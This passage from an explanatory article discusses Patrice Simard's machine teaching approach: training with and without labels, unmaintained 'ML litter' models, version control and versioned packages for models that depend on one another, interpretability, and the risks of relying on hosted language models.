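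Microsoft says the older method, which trains on labeled examples, is for customers who need extremely high accuracy or fast responses. The quick method recognizes only types of details that Microsoft has defined in advance. Given Simard's example "make doctor appointment after Hawaii vacation," it could probably tell that the user wants an appointment, but an app that needs to identify the vacation as a separate type of detail might still require labeled examples.

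Language models have changed the answers to the position paper's survey as well. Someone who can't program can now get a playable Tetris by asking for one, and models that accept images can name common kitchen utensils without any teaching. The user doesn't have to decompose either task. But the models' training data included many descriptions of both tasks. It didn't include a particular company's rules for which emails count as a quote, so someone still has to explain them.

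It is less certain how well ordinary domain experts do this. In the study by Nakamura, Tan and Yean, better instructions made a large difference to the results, but researchers wrote them. Šuppa and Kopčan likewise took their label definitions from published papers, and the untrained model still performed worse than most of the specialized ones. A nurse or a lawyer may know the subject just as well but have much less practice writing definitions. Much of Simard's third step therefore still holds, since the person's explanation can limit the result even when the model is capable and computation is cheap.

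The other difficulty is checking the result. Microsoft's instructions for the method with labels include reviewing the model's performance and improving the model before deployment. The instructions for the quick method go straight from writing the descriptions to deployment. A customer who follows them has no labeled examples to test the model on, and so lacks even the single accuracy score that the non-experts Yang and colleagues interviewed relied on too much.

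## Keeping control of models after they are built

A model can stop working after a company deploys it, because the data, the task and the staff change. The people responsible for a model have control of it if they can reproduce it, find the cause of an error and correct it, and hand the model on to someone else. Simard thought companies often lost this control because of the way they built their models.

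### How a model becomes litter

In the Microsoft Research podcast, Simard told a story he said he had "seen repeated over and over." A program manager decides to use machine learning for a task, such as finding recipes, and outsources the labeling. This takes a few rounds because the directions need correcting. A machine learning expert then recommends an algorithm and its settings, and engineers write the features.

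The first version of the model is "a catastrophe." It confuses cooking recipes with numerical recipes, which are methods of calculation, and misses important kinds of recipe. The team repeats the cycle until the model does exactly what they want.

Six months later, the incoming pages and the meaning of "recipe" have changed, and some of the old features are no longer available. The machine learning expert now works at Facebook, Google or Amazon, and nobody still at the company can reproduce the model.

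Simard uses the term *ML litter* for models that nobody dares remove, even though nobody knows whether they still work properly. If someone does remove one, "suddenly everyone screams," because another model was using its output as a feature. Even the people who depend on that feature don't know whether it performs as it should.

He said this wastes an enormous amount of resources but gave no figure. Simard and colleagues cite one account of the problem, from a panel at an internal Microsoft conference in 2016. The host asked the audience for their "worst nightmare" in building models, and a woman answered that the data, the person and the model might all disappear. She said she had seen this "hundreds of times in Bing." Her answer suggests the problem was familiar inside Microsoft, but it doesn't show how common it was elsewhere.

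### Saving what the teacher creates

Programmers use version control to record each change to a program's source code and go back to earlier versions. Simard wanted teachers to do the same with labels, features and schemas, and to save everything relevant to a model together. "You will always be able to reproduce your models," he said.

Simard and colleagues compare the learning algorithm to a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program a computer can run. Programmers keep the source code and can compile it again. Similarly, a team that keeps everything its teacher created could train the model again. The tool would store labels, features and schemas in separate files, making it easier to merge the work of several teachers.

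The paper makes a narrower claim than the podcast does. It states that a team can reproduce a model if its features and training are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. Training often isn't deterministic, because many algorithms begin with random numbers. A team can save those numbers, but it also needs the same version of the training software.

Features can also cause trouble when they rely on outside data. Suppose the recipe classifier uses a page's rating from another company's website. Version control preserves the instruction to look up the rating, but that instruction is useless if the website closes, so the team needs to save the ratings too.

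Simard would put a teacher's labels under version control but saw no need to do this for records of which search results people clicked. He distinguished data that a person creates on purpose from data that a company collects automatically. A teacher who labels a page for one part of a larger concept has a reason for doing so and spends time on it, whereas click records build up without anyone intending to teach anything.

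This keeps the stored material small and protects the part that is hardest to replace. But a model that learned from clicks can't be reproduced without them. If one of the recipe classifier's features predicts whether people will click on a page, retraining that predictor on new clicks changes the feature and may change the classifier. Simard's remedy therefore works best for models that depend entirely on teachers.

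The same distinction explains why Simard found the term "Software 2.0" too weak. People use it for programs that come from training on data instead of hand-written code. He said the name suggested an evolution, while he wanted "something far more radical." In his view, software is intentional because a programmer writes every function for a purpose, but people who talk about Software 2.0 are often thinking of large amounts of data that nobody labeled with a purpose. Later in the interview, he still used the term, "according to my definition," for the intentional data itself.

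### Interchangeable algorithms and teachers

Saved labels and features are only useful if someone else can take over the work. Simard argued in the podcast that if learned models are interchangeable, teachers are interchangeable too. He considered this essential for productivity because the person who starts a project may not finish or maintain it.

The part about algorithms has some support. In the ICE experiment, the labels still worked after the team replaced the teachers' dictionaries, so they were useful beyond the setup they were made for. Simard and colleagues admit that a new algorithm may need more teaching, but they want the teaching language to stay the same.

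Teachers are not necessarily interchangeable, even though a new teacher inherits the old one's labels. According to the position paper, teachers don't know the rule they apply when labeling. A new teacher can see that the old one accepted a page about fried crickets as a recipe, but still not know whether the old one would have accepted a page about feeding crickets to a pet lizard.

Written instructions only partly solve this, because even the three researchers in the study by Nakamura, Tan and Yean often disagreed when applying the same instructions.

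One helpful suggestion in the position paper is to treat the teacher's searches as documentation. If the record shows that the first teacher searched for "source of proteins," a successor knows that the insect recipes were intentional. Schemas are also easier to pass on than labeling habits. If a teacher decides that golf no longer counts as a sport, a successor can see and reverse that decision.

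### Named concepts and black boxes

People often call a model a *black box* if they can see its inputs and outputs but can't understand how it gets from one to the other. Simard and colleagues accept that each small model in a decomposition may be a black box. They claim that people can still understand the whole, because the hierarchy of concepts is visible and each concept has a name, labels and features that a person can inspect.

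The gardening classifier, for example, uses a smaller classifier for botanical gardens. If the gardening classifier rejects a page about growing roses, the teacher can check the smaller classifier's score. A high score means the smaller classifier has probably misclassified the page as one about a botanical garden, and the teacher can work on that classifier. If the score is low, the cause must be elsewhere. One large model trained only on "gardening" and "not gardening" has no such intermediate score to check. Simard also wanted teachers to test each skill before building on it, as teachers of people do.

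But a name describes what the teacher meant a model to learn. The botanical garden classifier may have learned to recognize opening hours and ticket prices instead. It would then give a high score to a garden center that sells tickets to a rose-pruning class, and the name would mislead anyone trying to explain the error. Inspecting the labels might not help, because they might fit both the intended rule and the learned one, just as the license plate rule fitted every car in Simard's parking lot. A teacher can use the hierarchy to find which part went wrong, but not to find out what that part has learned.

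At a NIPS symposium in Long Beach on 7 December 2017, researchers debated whether interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model, is necessary for machine learning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists Simard among the symposium's five organizers, and NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists him as a speaker. LeCun argued that interpretability is unnecessary and that testing is what matters, and he pointed out that people used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana countered that people can find some faults in testing only if they can interpret the results. Simard probably sided with Caruana, since his position paper names interpretability as one of the measures of machine teaching, but his arguments are harder to document. *My NIPS write up*, a blog post by a conference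 attendee, links to a recording of the debate.

### When one model depends on another

In the podcast, Simard credited "a famous paper from the Google team" with identifying the problems behind ML litter. The position paper cites a 2014 workshop paper by Sculley and colleagues, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. Technical debt is the extra work a team creates for itself later by choosing a quick solution now. The workshop paper's analysis is also an objection to Simard's own method, because decomposition deliberately makes models depend on other models.

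Improving one model can break another that uses its scores, as an invented example shows. A recipe classifier gives most recipes a score of about 0.8 and most other pages about 0.4. Another team's meal planner treats every page that scores above 0.7 as a recipe. The first team then retrains its classifier, which now separates the two groups more clearly, giving recipes about 0.6 and other pages about 0.1. The first team lowers its own cutoff to 0.35, but the meal planner still uses 0.7 and stops finding recipes.

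Sculley and colleagues sum up the wider problem as "changing anything changes everything." A model learns how much weight to give each input based on the others, so changing one input can make the other weights wrong. They also warn that teams may use a model's output without the model's owner knowing, which is why removing the old model surprises everyone in Simard's story.

To address this, Simard and colleagues propose *versioned packages*, which programmers already use for shared code. A teacher groups closely related models into what the paper calls a "solution" and trains them together. A model that uses a model from another solution refers to a particular version of it. Retraining the recipe classifier would then not affect the meal planner until its teacher chose to switch to the new version.

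This would prevent the sudden failure in the example, but if the new recipe classifier corrects a serious error, the meal planner keeps the error until its teacher switches. The company must also keep the old version running, and if five models depend on five different versions, it has to keep all five. This looks much like the litter Simard wanted to clear away, except that the company would know why each version was there. Sculley and colleagues had already noted that old versions go stale and that maintaining several of them adds to technical debt.

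A teacher who does switch to the new version still has to check whether it works in their own model. Models within a solution train together, so a change to one can immediately affect the others. According to the position paper, a single large model requires "laborious testing of the entire model" after each setback. A teacher with twenty connected models might have to do nearly as much testing, although they would have a better idea of where to start.

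Packages also don't identify every user of a model, because a team that copies recipe scores from a shared database leaves no package reference. The company could prevent this by restricting access to the scores, but that requires a rule about how teams work, which a better teaching tool can't supply.

### Prompts and hosted models

Many applications now rely on a prompt, a set of written instructions for a language model that another company often hosts. Prompts make part of Simard's remedy easier because they are written deliberately and are usually short enough to save and compare with earlier versions in seconds. But the application's owner can't save a hosted model, which in the position paper's analogy is like having the source code while someone else owns the compiler.

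The owner of that compiler can withdraw it, as Microsoft did with LUIS. Customers who had saved their example sentences and keywords could use them to teach a replacement, but they could check whether it behaved the same way only if they had also saved the old model's answers.

Replacing the model behind a prompt can also change what the prompt does. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, clearer instructions helped most of the newer models but made two small ones worse. This shows why changing models is risky, but the study didn't follow one hosted model through its provider's updates, so it doesn't show how often applications break.

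A team can regain some control by downloading a publicly released model and storing a copy, but it then has to run the model itself. A team that stays with a hosted model can save test examples with correct answers and rerun them whenever the model changes. Those answers are labels, so some labeling may remain necessary even when building the model requires none.

### What Simard thought could go wrong

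Near the end of the podcast, the host asked Simard what could go wrong when tools like his let nonexperts use machine learning. He answered, "Oh, god! Do you want to go there?"

Simard began with expert systems, which he said hadn't worked out because their builders had no good way to break giant collections of rules into simple problems. Deep learning, in his view, had been far more successful, but it didn't break problems down either and had become too complex for people to understand. He placed machine teaching between the two.

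Then he asked, "What if I'm wrong?" He worried that he might be pulling many people in the wrong direction. He said that he truly believed in the approach and had the fortitude to overcome his doubts, but that the question still kept him up at night. He did not discuss misuse, or what might happen if a nonexpert used a faulty model without realizing it was faulty.
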